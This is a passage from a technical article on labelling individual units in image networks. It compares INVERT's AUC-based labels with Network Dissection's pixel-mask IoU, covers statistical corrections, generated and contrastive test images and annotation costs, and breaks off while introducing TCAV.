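None of the formulas contains an attribute, because the vocabulary consists of kinds of things. If neuron 88 responds to large, boxy shapes, INVERT can at best list boxy vehicles. Similarly, it might label a stripe detector "zebra OR tiger". To get the label "striped", a researcher would need a probe dataset with attribute labels, such as CUB or ImageNet-Attribute.

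### Neuron 154 and the missing watermark

Bykov and colleagues also show that a neuron can get the wrong label when the probe dataset has no label for the right concept. Researchers already knew that networks trained on ImageNet can respond to Chinese watermarks, which appear on some of its photographs. For neuron 154, in the same layer of ResNet18, the best single label was "African chameleon". Bykov and colleagues then added 100 random ImageNet photographs to the probe dataset, 50 overlaid with random Chinese text and 50 with random Latin text. The best label changed to "Chinese text", with an AUC of 0.99.

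This layer feeds directly into the class scores, and neuron 154 and a box detector are two of the three units with the greatest weight for the class "carton". Chinese text therefore seems to raise the network's score for "carton", which is a serious flaw if someone uses the network to sort photographs without watermarks.

This is a convincing way to test a suspicion, and it took only 100 artificial images and no retraining. But Bykov and colleagues had to suspect watermarks before they could add them. A researcher who didn't suspect them would have found no sign of them in the label "African chameleon", which passed the method's significance test.

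### What the significance test can rule out

The AUC equals the Mann–Whitney statistic divided by the number of image pairs, and the test relies on the known behaviour of that statistic under pure chance. Suppose n₁ images have the concept, n₀ do not, and the unit's activation has nothing to do with it. Ignoring ties, the AUC then varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of

√((n₁ + n₀ + 1) / (12 n₁n₀)).

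For one ImageNet class, with 50 images against 49,950, the AUC expected by chance has a standard deviation of 0.041 around 0.5. An AUC above about 0.58 therefore gives a p-value below 0.05, meaning that chance alone would produce a result this far from 0.5 less than 5% of the time. In one example from Bykov and colleagues, a deliberately poor label has a p-value of 0.35, while INVERT's own labels for the same unit all have p-values below 0.005.

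That comparison overstates the evidence, because the p-value is only valid for a label chosen before looking at the data, and INVERT reports the best of at least 1,473. If a unit produced random numbers, there would be a better than 90% chance that at least one of the 1,000 classes would have a p-value below 0.005. The simplest correction divides the p-value threshold by the number of candidates. With 1,473 concepts, the AUC of a single class would then have to exceed about 0.67 instead of 0.58. For longer formulas, the correction has to count every formula that the search could have returned. Neuron 88 would still pass easily, since an AUC of 0.96 on 150 images is more than 19 standard deviations above chance.

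Broad categories have the opposite problem. For a category that covers 5,000 of the 50,000 images, an AUC of 0.51 is significant at the 0.05 level, even though the category is useless as a description of the unit. The test can rule out chance, but the size of the AUC matters more.

Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, apply the same correction to a different question, namely how far a measured score can be from the score on unlimited data. For the AUC, their margin of error is

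√(ln(2m/δ) / (2ρ(1 − ρ)n)),

where n is the number of images, ρ the share that have the concept, m the number of candidate concepts and δ the accepted risk of being wrong. With INVERT's 50,000 images and 1,473 concepts, and a risk of 5%, the margin is 0.33 for a concept with 50 images and 0.03 for one that covers a tenth of the dataset. These are worst-case figures, and the actual error is usually much smaller. Still, the AUC is least reliable for rare concepts, which are the ones INVERT tends to choose.

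Yan and colleagues also propose a test of whether a label is stable. They draw a new probe dataset of the same size from the old one, allowing repeats, and run the labelling method again. After 100 rounds, they list the most frequent labels until the list accounts for at least 95 rounds. A long list means that the label depends on which images happened to be in the dataset. The list's guarantee assumes that the right concept is among the candidates. That assumption was false for neuron 154 before Bykov and colleagues added the watermarks, and resampling could not have revealed the problem.

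### Which scores notice a wrong label

Even with unlimited data, a score can favour the wrong concept for a unit. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, ran two tests on 18 measures of how well a concept matches a unit. Both tests start with the correct concept. The missing labels test deletes half of its positive labels at random, which imitates a concept that is too specific. The extra labels test adds positive labels at random until their number doubles, which imitates a concept that is too general. A good measure should give a lower score in both cases, and they required a visible drop for more than 90% of units, both in real vision and language models and in simulations.

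Only five measures passed: correlation, cosine similarity, F1, IoU and AUPRC, the area under a curve that plots precision against recall. Oikarinen and colleagues also checked how well each measure separates right from wrong labels for units whose function is known, such as those in the output layer. On that scale, 1 is perfect and random guessing is close to 0. These are the results for the five measures and some of those that failed:

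| Measure | Drop with missing labels | Drop with extra labels | Right against wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99% of units | 100% | 0.88 |
| Cosine similarity | 99% | 99% | 0.87 |
| AUPRC | 96% | 99% | 0.84 |
| F1 | 94% | 100% | 0.81 |
| IoU | 94% | 100% | 0.81 |
| AUC as in INVERT | 53% | 100% | 0.76 |
| Accuracy | 24% | 70% | 0.72 |
| Difference in mean activation | 60% | 99% | 0.70 |
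| Share of top images that fit the label | 99% | 0% | 0.67 |

INVERT's AUC fails because it ignores how rare a concept is. Suppose a unit ranks all 50 fire engines above the other 49,950 images, so the AUC for "fire engine" is 1. If 25 of the fire engines lose their label, the AUC stays above 0.999, because the 25 that keep it still outrank almost every other image. The F1 for the unit's top 50 images falls from 1 to 0.67. INVERT therefore scores a complete label and a fragment of it almost equally. If the unit responds slightly more to one kind of truck than to others, the fragment may even score higher, which probably explains why single classes so often had the highest AUC. The minimum share counteracts this, but the researcher has to guess the right value.

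The last row of the table describes a common check, in which researchers show people the images that activate a unit most and ask whether the label fits. This check can't reveal that a label is too broad. For a unit that detects pets, for example, "animal" would fit every image.

Oikarinen and colleagues regard these tests as a minimum, so a measure can pass them and still have flaws. Cosine similarity, for example, is sensitive to a unit's average activation. Correlation looks like the best choice for image-level labels, since it passed both tests, did best on known units and needs no threshold. It could easily replace the AUC in INVERT without changes to the rest of the algorithm.

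### Testing labels on new images

A more direct way to avoid the problem of searching is to choose the label on one set of images and test it on another. Bykov and colleagues did something close to this with Caltech101, a collection of object photographs. For each of 46 Caltech101 classes with a counterpart in ImageNet, they picked the unit with the highest AUC for that counterpart. They then used these units as a classifier, without training on Caltech101. In four networks, accuracy was between 40% and 63%, compared with about 2% for guessing. With ten units per class, combined by taking the lowest activation, one network reached 86%, although AlexNet fell from 44% to 31%. Training a final layer in the conventional way gave 92% to 98%. These results show that the labels carry over to new photographs, at least for objects.

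Concept induction is an older technique that uses formal logic to find a description that separates one group of examples from another. Dalal, Rayan and colleagues (2024), in *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods for Hidden Neuron Activation Analysis*, applied it to the units of a network to widen the vocabulary while keeping human labels. They start from lists of the objects in each image. These lists come from a dataset with pixel masks, which the method doesn't use. They then connect each object name to a hierarchy of about two million categories taken from Wikipedia, and a logic program looks for a category, or a combination of categories, that fits the images that activate a unit but not those that leave it inactive. The method also includes a test on new images.

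Sen Sarma, Akkamahadevi and Hitzler (2025), in *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN*, repeated the procedure with a network trained to recognise ten kinds of scene. For each of the 64 units in one layer, they counted an image as active if it reached at least 80% of the unit's highest activation, and as inactive if it reached at most 20%. The program ranks labels by coverage:

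coverage = (active images that fit + inactive images that don't fit) / all active and inactive images.

The coverage score is accuracy, so a label that fits no image can score close to 1 when few images activate the neuron. The scores of 0.89 to nearly 1 for the labels that Sen Sarma and colleagues confirmed are therefore weak evidence for those labels.

Sen Sarma and colleagues' next step is a much stronger test. They searched Google Images for each label and ran up to 100 of the results through the network. They used 80% of these images to confirm the label, and counted it as confirmed if at least 80% of them activated the unit. Of the 64 units, 32 passed. On the remaining images, 29 of these 32 units responded significantly more to their own label than to other labels (Mann–Whitney test). Because the remaining images were not used to choose the labels, the p-values need correction only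 for the number of units, not for the search over labels. INVERT could get the same protection by choosing labels on half of the ImageNet validation set and testing them on the other half.

Some confirmed labels are still imprecise. The "crosswalk" unit had a median activation of 3.20 on pictures of crosswalks and 0 on pictures for other labels, but the "fence" unit's medians were 3.07 and 1.61. Six units have the label "snowy mountain", which is also one of the ten scenes the network learned to recognise. A unit labelled "toilet tissue" may likewise respond to bathrooms in general, since an image's list of objects does not show which of them activated the unit.

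### Generating the test images

New images can also be generated. In *CoSy*, Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024) use a text-to-image model to make pictures of what a unit's label describes, then compare the unit's activations on them with those on ordinary photographs. They report the AUC, and the difference in mean activation divided by the standard deviation on the photographs. They checked the procedure on output units, whose correct labels are known. Correct labels had an average AUC of 0.98 or 0.99, and random labels had one between 0.44 and 0.49.

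Kopf and colleagues then compared labelling methods on 50 units from each of six networks. INVERT's labels had average AUCs between 0.73 and 0.96. Those from CLIP-Dissect, which uses CLIP to match a unit's activations with words, had averages between 0.78 and 0.95. MILAN, which writes captions for the image regions that activate a unit, never exceeded 0.65. INVERT may have an advantage, since it chooses labels by AUC. Some of MILAN's labels, such as "white areas", are hard for an image generator to draw, which may lower its scores. Attributes in general could have this problem, since "white" may be the correct label for a unit even though there is no typical picture of white.

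All the methods did worse in the lower layers of ResNet18, where units tend to respond to simple features such as colours and textures. Kopf and colleagues suggest that such features may be hard to put into words. These features may also be hard to draw, which could lower the scores even when the labels are right.

A deeper problem, according to Oikarinen and colleagues, is that the ordinary photographs count as lacking the concept, although some of them have it. Because the image labels are incomplete, the evaluation needs a measure that is insensitive to missing labels. The AUC and the difference in means are both insensitive in this way, so neither can detect when a neuron's label is too specific.

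In *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026), a language model proposes a label for a unit, an image generator draws it, and the language model uses the unit's average activation on the images to propose another label. After ten rounds, the labels had an average AUC of 0.95 on CoSy, compared with 0.82 for INVERT. But over real images, the correlation between the unit's activation and the label's score from SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP, was only about 0.05 for LINE and 0.02 for INVERT. A label can thus describe pictures that strongly activate a unit and still predict very little about its activation on ordinary photographs. LINE's CoSy scores also fell when the search used a different image generator from the evaluation, although they stayed above those of the other methods.

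### Contrastive examples

Most automatic methods use only the images that strongly activate a unit, so they can easily label it with something that often appears beside the concept it detects. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (Bouanani, Berend and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a unit that detects cartons. Cats often sit in cartons, so a model given only the unit's top images may label it "cat". To prevent this, Bouanani and colleagues pair each top image with the most similar image, as measured by CLIP, among those that activate the unit less than average. A pair might show a cat in a carton and a cat without one.

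They use the pairs in two ways. One is to show both groups to a vision-language model and ask what appears in the first group but not in the second. For 200 units with three proposed labels each, this gave 529 different labels out of 600, compared with 390 when the model saw only the top images. The other is to remove what the two images have in common before choosing a label. If a is CLIP's vector for an active image and c its vector for the similar inactive one, both of length 1, the adjusted vector is

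a − γ(a · c)c,

where γ is a number from 0 to 1 that controls how much to remove. Bouanani and colleagues average the adjusted vectors, giving more weight to images with higher activations, and pick the label whose text vector is the closest match.

For one unit, the other methods produced the label "spider" or "garden spider", while the contrastive method produced "spider web". One of the unit's top images shows a web without a spider, which supports that label. Images generated for the contrastive labels activated the units 6% more strongly than those for CLIP-Dissect's labels, and 14% more strongly than those for labels from the same kind of pipeline without the subtraction. On real images the advantage was small, and a method that fits concepts to the unit's whole range of activations had a higher correlation, 0.28 compared with 0.24.

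Removing too much can also produce a nonsensical label. For a unit that detects elephants, the similar inactive images showed other animals in the same habitat. Full removal (γ = 1) took out most of the information that an elephant is an animal, and the label became "elephant tree", the name of a plant. With γ = 0.5, the label was "African elephant". The risk is greatest when all the images look alike. In a test on photographs of skin lesions, the active and inactive images had an average similarity of 0.96. At that similarity, full removal leaves a vector with 28% of its original length.

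### Human labels or a vision-language model

The main advantage of using a vision-language model is a larger vocabulary. CLIP-Dissect can label a neuron with any of the 20,000 most common English words, whereas INVERT is limited to the labels in its dataset. In tests by Zaigrajew and colleagues, the language model found a better label than any in the ImageNet vocabulary for a quarter of the units on average. For one unit, the best class names included "pool table" and "dumbbell", while the language model produced "weightlifting". Such a model might also have proposed "Chinese text", a concept that Bykov and colleagues had to suspect themselves.

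The drawback is that the labels then depend on a second network, CLIP, which nobody fully understands. When INVERT gives a strange label, a researcher can look up the images with that label to see why it was chosen. "Elephant tree" was chosen because of how CLIP represents words and pictures, which is much harder to inspect. Yan and colleagues found that CLIP-Dissect gave some units labels as abstract as "fostering" and "bibliographic". Dalal and colleagues report that CLIP-Dissect may also fail to give a low-level concept when one is needed, for example by labelling a unit "zebra" when it responds to stripes. A dataset with the attribute label "striped" for many kinds of animals and objects can distinguish a unit that responds to stripes from one that responds to zebras.

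It therefore makes sense to let a model propose labels and to test them with human labels on real images wherever people can provide them, which is harder in specialised fields. For the skin lesions, Bouanani and colleagues started with a vocabulary that included the dataset's eight diagnoses. Adding labels that GPT-5.2 proposed from the active images improved the match by 13% on average, and adding labels it proposed from contrasting pairs improved it by 35%. One unit's label changed from "trichoscopic close-up", a way of taking the photograph, to "longitudinal nail streaks". But another vision-language model scored the match, so a mistake that both models share would go unnoticed.

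## Image labels compared with pixel masks

A pixel mask shows where a concept is in an image, so it can in principle distinguish a unit that responds to stripes from one that responds to the grass behind the zebra. The best-known method for naming units relies on masks for this reason, while Bykov and colleagues designed INVERT partly to avoid needing them. Few experiments directly compare masks with image-level labels, and the one that found the largest difference is the least informative.

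### How Network Dissection names a unit

In *Network Dissection* (2017), Bau, Zhou and colleagues treated each unit as a crude outlining tool and looked for the concept it outlined best. Their probe dataset, Broden (from "broadly and densely labeled"), merges five older collections and covers 1,197 concepts:

| Kind of concept | Number | Average images per concept | Marking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | 468 | 38 | Whole image |
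| Object | 584 | 491 | Outline |
| Part | 234 | 854 | Outline |
| Material | 32 | 1,703 | Outline |
| Texture | 47 | 140 | Whole image |
| Colour | 11 | 59,250 | Software names the colour of each pixel |

The numbers add up to more than 1,197, presumably because some names occur under more than one kind. Even the standard mask dataset uses image-level labels for 515 of its concepts (43%), which are the scenes and textures. The textures are among the concepts most like "striped" or "spotted".

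For each unit, Bau and colleagues collect the activations at every position in every image and find the threshold that only the top 0.5% exceed. They enlarge each activation map to the size of the image and keep the area above the threshold as the unit's region. For each concept they then compute

IoU = (pixels in both the region and the mask) / (pixels in at least one of them),

adding up both counts over all the images before dividing. They leave out images that have no label of the same kind, such as a material. The unit takes the name of the concept with the highest IoU, and it counts as a detector of that concept if the IoU is above 0.04.

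That cut-off is low. If a unit's region and a concept's mask are the same size, an IoU of 0.04 means they share less than 8% of their area, so over 90% of a "dog detector" unit's region could cover things other than dogs. Bau and colleagues report that a different cut-off changes the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks they compare. The method is therefore safer for ranking networks than for describing any single unit.

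The 0.5% threshold also limits the IoU of common concepts. Every pixel in Broden has one of eleven colour names, so a colour covers about 9% of the pixels on average. A region that covers 0.5% of the pixels can reach an IoU of at most 0.005/0.09, or about 0.055, even if it lies entirely on that colour. If a colour covers more than 12.5% of the pixels, no unit could pass the IoU cut-off for it.

### Human ratings and rotated units

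Bau and colleagues checked the names that Network Dissection gave to units in an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes. They showed paid raters 15 images per unit, with the most activating patches highlighted, and asked whether a phrase described most of the patches. Some phrases came from people and others from Network Dissection. In the last convolutional layer, raters confirmed a human description for 194 of the 256 units. For those units, a second group of raters accepted 91% of the human descriptions and 71% of the automatic ones. In the first layer, the figures were 82% and 37%. Raters accepted fewer automatic descriptions there because Broden has few words for simple patterns.

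These ratings can reveal a mismatch in vocabulary, although, like any check on top images, they can't show that a name is too broad. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) shows one unit that people described as "windows" and the method labelled "chequered". Both may be reasonable descriptions of the same grid of panes.

Bau and colleagues also used the method to test whether it makes sense to name single units after concepts. They multiplied the 256 activations at each position by a random rotation matrix, so each new unit was a mixture of all the old ones. A network can undo the rotation in its next layer and classify images exactly as before, but the number of different concepts with a detector fell by 80%. A linear probe on average-pooled activations, with a penalty on squared weights, would score the same before and after the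 rotation, so a high probe score is no reason to expect that any single unit matches the concept.

### The same concepts learned from masks and from labels

Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, used Broden to learn combinations of units in two ways. The first used masks. At each position, they marked each unit as on or off, with the same 0.5% threshold, and learned weights so that the position belonged to the concept if

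w₁ × (unit 1 on) + w₂ × (unit 2 on) + … > 0.

They could do this for the 682 concepts with masks. The second was an ordinary linear probe on average-pooled activations, trained on image-level labels for 1,189 concepts.

Combinations usually beat the best single unit in both tasks. In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, they did at least as well for 88.1% of concepts in classification and 75.7% in segmentation. In the first layer, the figures were 87.8% and 91.6%, so the advantage became less common with depth in segmentation but barely changed in classification. The exceptions were mostly concepts with few examples or, in segmentation, objects that covered less than 1% of the image. In the last layer, 103 of the 133 classification failures involved concepts with at most 20 positive training images.

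The two tasks also needed different numbers of units. Classification levelled off at about 15 units for scenes and by 50 for most other kinds of concept. Segmentation did best with 8 units for parts and materials, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. The threshold probably explains part of the figure for colours. It lets a single unit cover only 0.5% of the pixels, so outlining a common colour takes many units regardless of how the network encodes it. This limit may also help explain why combinations of units outlined some colours up to four times as well as the best single unit.

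The clearest difference concerns what the learned weights resemble. Fong and Vedaldi compared the weight vectors of different concepts by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way. These were some of the nearest neighbours:

| Concept | Nearest when learned from masks | Nearest when learned from image labels |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | cat (0.81), horse (0.73), muzzle (0.73) | muzzle (0.73), paw (0.65), tail (0.52) |
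| Wheel | bicycle (0.86), motorbike (0.66), carriage (0.54) | headlight (0.66), car (0.53), bicycle (0.52) |
| House | building (0.77), henhouse (0.62), balcony (0.56) | path (0.56), dacha (0.54), hovel (0.54) |
| Bedroom | no masks | headboard (0.90), bed (0.85), pillow (0.84) |

With image labels, "wheel" is close to "headlight", which appears in the same photographs but in a different place. This is to be expected, since the labels don't give locations and a headlight is good evidence that a photograph contains a wheel.

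Fong and Vedaldi trained each concept's segmentation weights on masks, using only images that contain the concept. To outline dogs in these images, the weights have to separate a dog from a sofa, but never from a cat. Units that respond to any furry animal are enough, which may be why the weights for "dog" and "cat" came out so similar. The probe also trained on images without dogs, including some with cats, so it had to learn to tell dogs from cats. Its similarities between concepts were also closer than those of the segmentation weights to the similarities in WordNet and in word vectors learned from text.

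The comparison suggests that pixel masks can't replace images without the concept. It doesn't isolate the effect of using masks instead of labels, though, because the two tasks also differ in their training images and in how they process activations.

### INVERT against Network Dissection

Bykov and colleagues compared INVERT with Network Dissection on units whose correct names they knew, the outputs of five trained networks. The table gives the share of outputs that each method named correctly:

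| Network | Task | Network Dissection | INVERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask R-CNN | Segmentation | 95.06% | 98.77% |
| FCN | Segmentation | 95.24% | 95.24% |
| ResNet18 | Classification | 19.2% | 73.2% |
| GoogLeNet | Classification | 19.7% | 82.2% |
| DenseNet161 | Classification | 19.1% | 86.9% |

The segmentation networks give a score for every pixel, so Network Dissection could use pixel masks, while INVERT took the maximum of each map and used only image labels. The percentages for Mask R-CNN correspond to 77 and 80 correct outputs out of 81, and the tie corresponds to 20 out of 21. INVERT's lead of three outputs is small, but the method did at least as well without any information about where objects were. These units are easy to name, though, because training pushed each one towards a single labelled class, and hidden units have no such target.

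The much larger gap on the classifiers is weak evidence against masks. A classifier outputs one number for the whole photograph, so it has no map to compare with a mask. Bykov and colleagues also had no real masks of the objects, so they made masks from bounding boxes.

A made-up case shows how this can go wrong. The test used 20,000 photographs, about 20 per class. If the output's single number is assigned to every pixel in the image, the top 0.5% of pixels make up 100 complete photographs. Suppose that for the "beagle" output, the 20 beagles rank highest and the other 80 photographs include 15 of the 20 basset hounds. The beagles' boxes fill 40% of each photograph and the bassets' boxes fill 80%. The IoU is 8/100, or 0.08, for "beagle" and 12/104, or about 0.12, for "basset". Network Dissection would label the output "basset", although the output ranks every beagle above every basset and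 its AUC for "beagle" is perfect.

Network Dissection's results hardly differed between the three classifiers, while INVERT's ranged from 73% to 87%. This suggests that the setup limited Network Dissection's results more than the networks themselves did. A fairer test would use hand-drawn masks and hidden units that have activation maps, but then the correct name for each unit would be unknown.

INVERT's speed advantage is less debatable. Bykov and colleagues timed it against Compositional Explanations, an extension of Network Dissection that searches for logical formulas, on 2,048 units of an object-detection network. INVERT took less time on the same graphics processor because it needs fewer operations to combine concepts. Combining "dog" and "not indoors" over 20,000 images takes 20,000 yes-or-no operations with image labels, compared with about a billion with masks of 224 by 224 pixels.

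### Why AUC and IoU choose different names

Bykov and colleagues also applied both scores to hidden units, in two networks trained to recognise scenes. Among concepts that had any overlap with a unit's region, the two scores agreed only weakly. The average rank correlation was between 0.27 and 0.36 in the four layers they tested, where 1 would mean that both scores put the concepts in the same order. The best single concept by one score therefore tended to do poorly on the other:

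| Layer | Chosen by AUC: AUC | Chosen by AUC: IoU | Chosen by IoU: AUC | Chosen by IoU: IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, layer 4 | 0.90 | 0.006 | 0.84 | 0.058 |
| ResNet18, layer 3 | 0.88 | 0.001 | 0.55 | 0.012 |
| DenseNet161, final features | 0.89 | 0.002 | 0.74 | 0.036 |
| DenseNet161, dense block 4 | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.69 | 0.015 |

The size of the concepts could explain much of the difference, so the difference doesn't necessarily mean that the names chosen by AUC describe things in the wrong place. INVERT tends to choose rare concepts. A scene label on 10 of 20,000 images covers 0.05% of the pixels, a tenth of the area of the unit's region, so its IoU can't exceed 0.1 even if the unit's region includes all ten images.

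Pooling may also explain why IoU and AUC can give a unit different names. For unit 205 in layer 3 of ResNet18, IoU chose "car" and AUC chose "ocean". Photographs of the ocean were among those with the highest average activation, yet the IoU for "ocean" was zero. Bykov and colleagues see this as a flaw of IoU. But a unit that is moderately active across a whole seascape can have a high average without any position reaching the top 0.5% of its activations. In that case, "car" could describe the unit's strongest responses and "ocean" its average response.

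IoU and AUC agree on easy cases. For the outputs of an object-detection network, the correct names had an average IoU of 0.84 and an average AUC of 0.96, while random names had 0.008 and 0.50. When the correct name is less clear, IoU did better than INVERT's AUC in tests by Oikarinen and colleagues. But correlation, which needs only image labels, also passed those tests, so the AUC's weakness does not show that masks are better than image labels.

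### Webbed feet and water

A small example separates the question of location from those of size and pooling. Unit A responds to webbed feet, and unit B responds to the water around them. The first four photographs show two water birds and two land birds:

| Photograph | Webbed feet | Unit A | Unit B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duck in shallow water | yes | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Gull in shallow water | yes | 0.8 | 0.8 |
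| Sparrow on a branch | no | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Finch on a wall | no | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Goose on dry land | yes | 0.9 | 0.05 |

On the first four, both units score higher for each bird with webbed feet than for each bird without, so both have an AUC of 1. Because the two units have identical numbers, no other score based on these labels could distinguish them. Each picture of a water bird can be divided into a 2-by-2 grid with the feet in one cell. Unit A is active only in that cell, so its region matches the mask exactly and its IoU is 1. Unit B is active in the other three cells, so its region doesn't overlap the mask and its IoU is 0.

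Adding the goose distinguishes the two units without a mask. Three birds now have webbed feet and two do not, which makes six pairs to rank. Unit A still ranks all six correctly. Unit B gives the goose a lower score than both land birds, so it ranks only four pairs correctly and its AUC falls to 0.67. More varied labelled images can therefore reveal some of the differences between units that a mask would reveal.

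How much they can do depends on how many exceptions the dataset contains. Let q be the share of webbed-footed birds that are away from water, and r the share of other pictures that do contain water. If unit B simply detects water, and ties count as half, then

AUC of B = 1 − (q + r)/2.

With 5% exceptions on each side, the water detector still has an AUC of 0.95 for webbed feet. The AUC falls to 0.75 only when the two exception rates, q and r, add up to 50%. For strongly linked properties, ordinary photo collections may contain far fewer exceptions than that. In that case, researchers would have to look for exceptions on purpose or give them more weight.

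Some properties almost always appear together, however varied the photographs. Nearly every visible webbed foot is attached to a leg, and every dog's muzzle to a dog. Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CFM*, faced a related problem when finding which sparse autoencoder latents stand for parts or special cases of what other latents represent. These latents are entries in a learned dictionary that describes a representation using a few active entries. Cows and fields often appear in the same photograph, so counting which latents are active in the same image could wrongly link the two. They instead counted latents that are active in the same small patch, and still checked how well the latents were localised against outlined objects and parts.

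Pixel masks can also fail to distinguish between units. Suppose unit C responds to any bird's foot, webbed or not. Its IoU on the pictures of water birds is 1, the same as unit A's. Only pictures of ordinary feet, labeled "no", would reveal the difference. Network Dissection would include such pictures if they had other outlined parts, and the extra region would lower unit C's IoU. Net2Vec's segmentation test would leave them out.

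### What an outline costs

The usual argument for image labels is price. Bearman, Russakovsky and colleagues (2015), in *What's the Point*, estimated the annotation time for PASCAL VOC, a collection of photographs with 20 classes of object:

| Annotation | Seconds per image |
|---|---|
| Yes or no for each class | 20.0 |
| Plus one click on each class present | 22.1 |
| Plus one squiggle on each class present | 34.9 |
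| Full outline of every object | 239.7 |

The first and last figures are calculated from published rates. A yes-or-no judgement takes about a second, so labelling an image for 20 classes takes about 20 seconds. The average image contains 1.5 of those classes and 2.8 objects. Annotating it with pixel masks therefore takes 18.5 seconds to rule out the absent classes and 79 seconds to outline each object, or about 240 seconds in total.

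The twelvefold difference doesn't apply directly to attributes, because labeling time grows with the number of attributes and outlining time with the number of objects. At one second per attribute, labeling a bird with the 312 attributes in CUB would take more than five minutes, and outlining the bird would add only about a quarter to that time. The same outline could be used for every attribute that applies to the whole bird. Attributes such as "yellow belly" or "webbed feet" would need a separate outline for each part, and the time required would rise quickly.

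Clicks seem worth the extra time. They added about 10% to the time needed to collect image labels, and 7.2% landed on the wrong class. A click can't show how far webbed feet extend, but it is enough to check whether a unit's strongest response is near the feet or out on the water. CUB's part locations are clicks of this kind.

### Masks from a short phrase

These estimates assume that a person draws each outline. Carion, Gustafson and colleagues (2025), in *SAM 3*, describe a model from Meta that takes an image and a short noun phrase, such as "striped cat", and outlines everything that matches. They measured how much it speeds up annotation on fine-grained kinds of food and drink that the model had not trained on:

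| Procedure | Phrase present | Phrase absent | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person starts from the phrase | 236 s | 71 s | 90 s |
| Person starts from SAM 3's masks | 205 s | 70 s | 86 s |
| People check the masks, then correct them | 207 s | 30 s | 50 s |
| AI models check the masks, people correct them | 152 s | 6 s | 23 s |

The average time fell by three quarters, mainly because 88.5% of the phrases did not apply to their image, and deciding that a phrase did not apply became twelve times as fast. When a phrase did apply, the work still took two and a half minutes. Most of the saving therefore came from deciding that something was absent, which is an image-level judgement.

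Checking masks can be much quicker in easier cases. In *Affordance2Action* (2026), which concerns the parts of objects a robot should use for a task, reviewers spent 4.5 seconds on each machine-made mask of a single object and accepted 76.6% without changes. Each mask took 10.4 seconds to check in images with several matching objects, and drawing one from scratch took about 90 seconds. At 4.5 seconds, checking a mask takes only a few times as long as giving a yes-or-no label.

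SAM 3 is better at outlining objects than at identifying them. On the benchmark by Carion and colleagues, which tests both abilities together, it reached 74% of the estimated human score. *TAG* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested them separately. In one example, SAM 3 outlined a cushion almost perfectly, with an IoU of 0.93, but labelled it a pillow. On the ADE20K dataset, keeping SAM 3's masks but giving them the correct class names raised the average IoU by 47.2 percentage points. Using perfect masks with SAM 3's own class scores did not improve the average IoU and may have lowered it slightly.

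Zhu and colleagues then froze SAM 3 and trained a small add-on using only image-level labels. Average IoU rose by 20.8 points with human labels and by 16.8 points with labels from a multimodal language model. Cheap image-level labels thus supply much of the information SAM 3 lacks. If a dataset already has such labels, a researcher could prompt SAM 3 to outline "webbed feet" only in photographs where a person has confirmed them, then have someone check the outlines.

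Attributes are still awkward to mask, because the phrase "striped cat" produces an outline of the cat rather than the stripes, much like the "black mirror" masks that Pham and colleagues describe. Carion and colleagues also note that SAM 3 doesn't support phrases with more than one or two attributes. A study that uses SAM 3's masks also depends on a second network, as does one that uses CLIP's labels.

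SAM 3 helps least in expert fields. Carion and colleagues report that it struggles with medical terms and types of aircraft unless it gets further training. *Medical SAM3* (2026) reports that it failed badly at outlining polyps in images of the bowel. A version with medical training reached Dice scores of 87.9% and 86.1% on two collections it had not trained on. Dice is twice the area shared by the predicted and reference masks, divided by the sum of their areas. Someone with medical knowledge still has to produce the masks for this training. Studying a network that was itself trained for segmentation requires no new masks, because its training data already includes them. *Demystifying Brain Tumor Segmentation Networks* applies Network Dissection to such networks to see whether separate units respond to regions such as swelling or dead tissue.

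### Concepts and networks that masks don't fit

Some attributes have no clear outline, however much effort goes into annotation. An annotator outlining "old" in a portrait could choose the wrinkles, the grey hair or the whole face, and "wet" in a street scene could mean the puddles, the coats or the weather. Carion and colleagues mention "cozy" and "large" as descriptions that people interpret differently, and they let annotators reject phrases that nobody can locate. Marking the whole face or image avoids the choice but distorts the score. If wrinkles cover 5% of a face and the mask covers all of it, a perfect wrinkle detector has an IoU of 0.05. An image-level label avoids this problem because it doesn't specify a region, although people may still disagree about who is old.

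Network Dissection also can't name units that have no activation map to compare with a mask, such as those in fully connected layers or in the summary vector of a vision transformer. INVERT can still name these units. Masks remain usable for a transformer's patch vectors because each one corresponds to a position in the image.

Units that detect small objects can score poorly against pixel masks because deep layers have coarse maps. In a 7-by-7 grid, each cell covers about 2% of the image. If a ring or a bird's eye takes up 0.5%, a unit that is active in exactly the right cell has an IoU of about 0.25. Fong and Vedaldi found that GoogLeNet's last layer, which has a grid of this size, did worse than a layer of another network with a 14-by-14 grid, and they attributed the difference to resolution. With image labels and max pooling, a unit that detects the ring could have an AUC of 1, but so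 could a unit that responds to the hand wearing it.

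## Testing whether the network uses the attribute

A pixel mask can help show that a unit responds to webbed feet and not to water, but neither masks nor image-level labels show whether the network uses that response. Information can be present in a network and go unused, as InternVL3.5's answers about the truck's blinker showed. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, found a similar gap in a small language model. Removing features that fed only a probe for toxic language cut the probe's score by more than half but left the model's next word unchanged. When they instead removed features that fed only the next word, that word always changed and the probe's score hardly moved.

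Escorcia and colleagues tested whether the network uses an attribute by switching off whole nodes, which also removes any other information those nodes carry. Most later methods change the representation along a single direction, which should affect less of that other information.

### TCAV step by step

The best-known of these methods is Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), which Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues introduced in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017). It can test, for example, whether a network's score for "zebra" depends on stripes.

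1. Collect photographs of striped things and a set of random photographs. Image-level labels are enough.
2. Run both sets through the network and record the activations f(x) at one layer. Kim and colleagues don't pool, so every position of every activation map is a separate entry.
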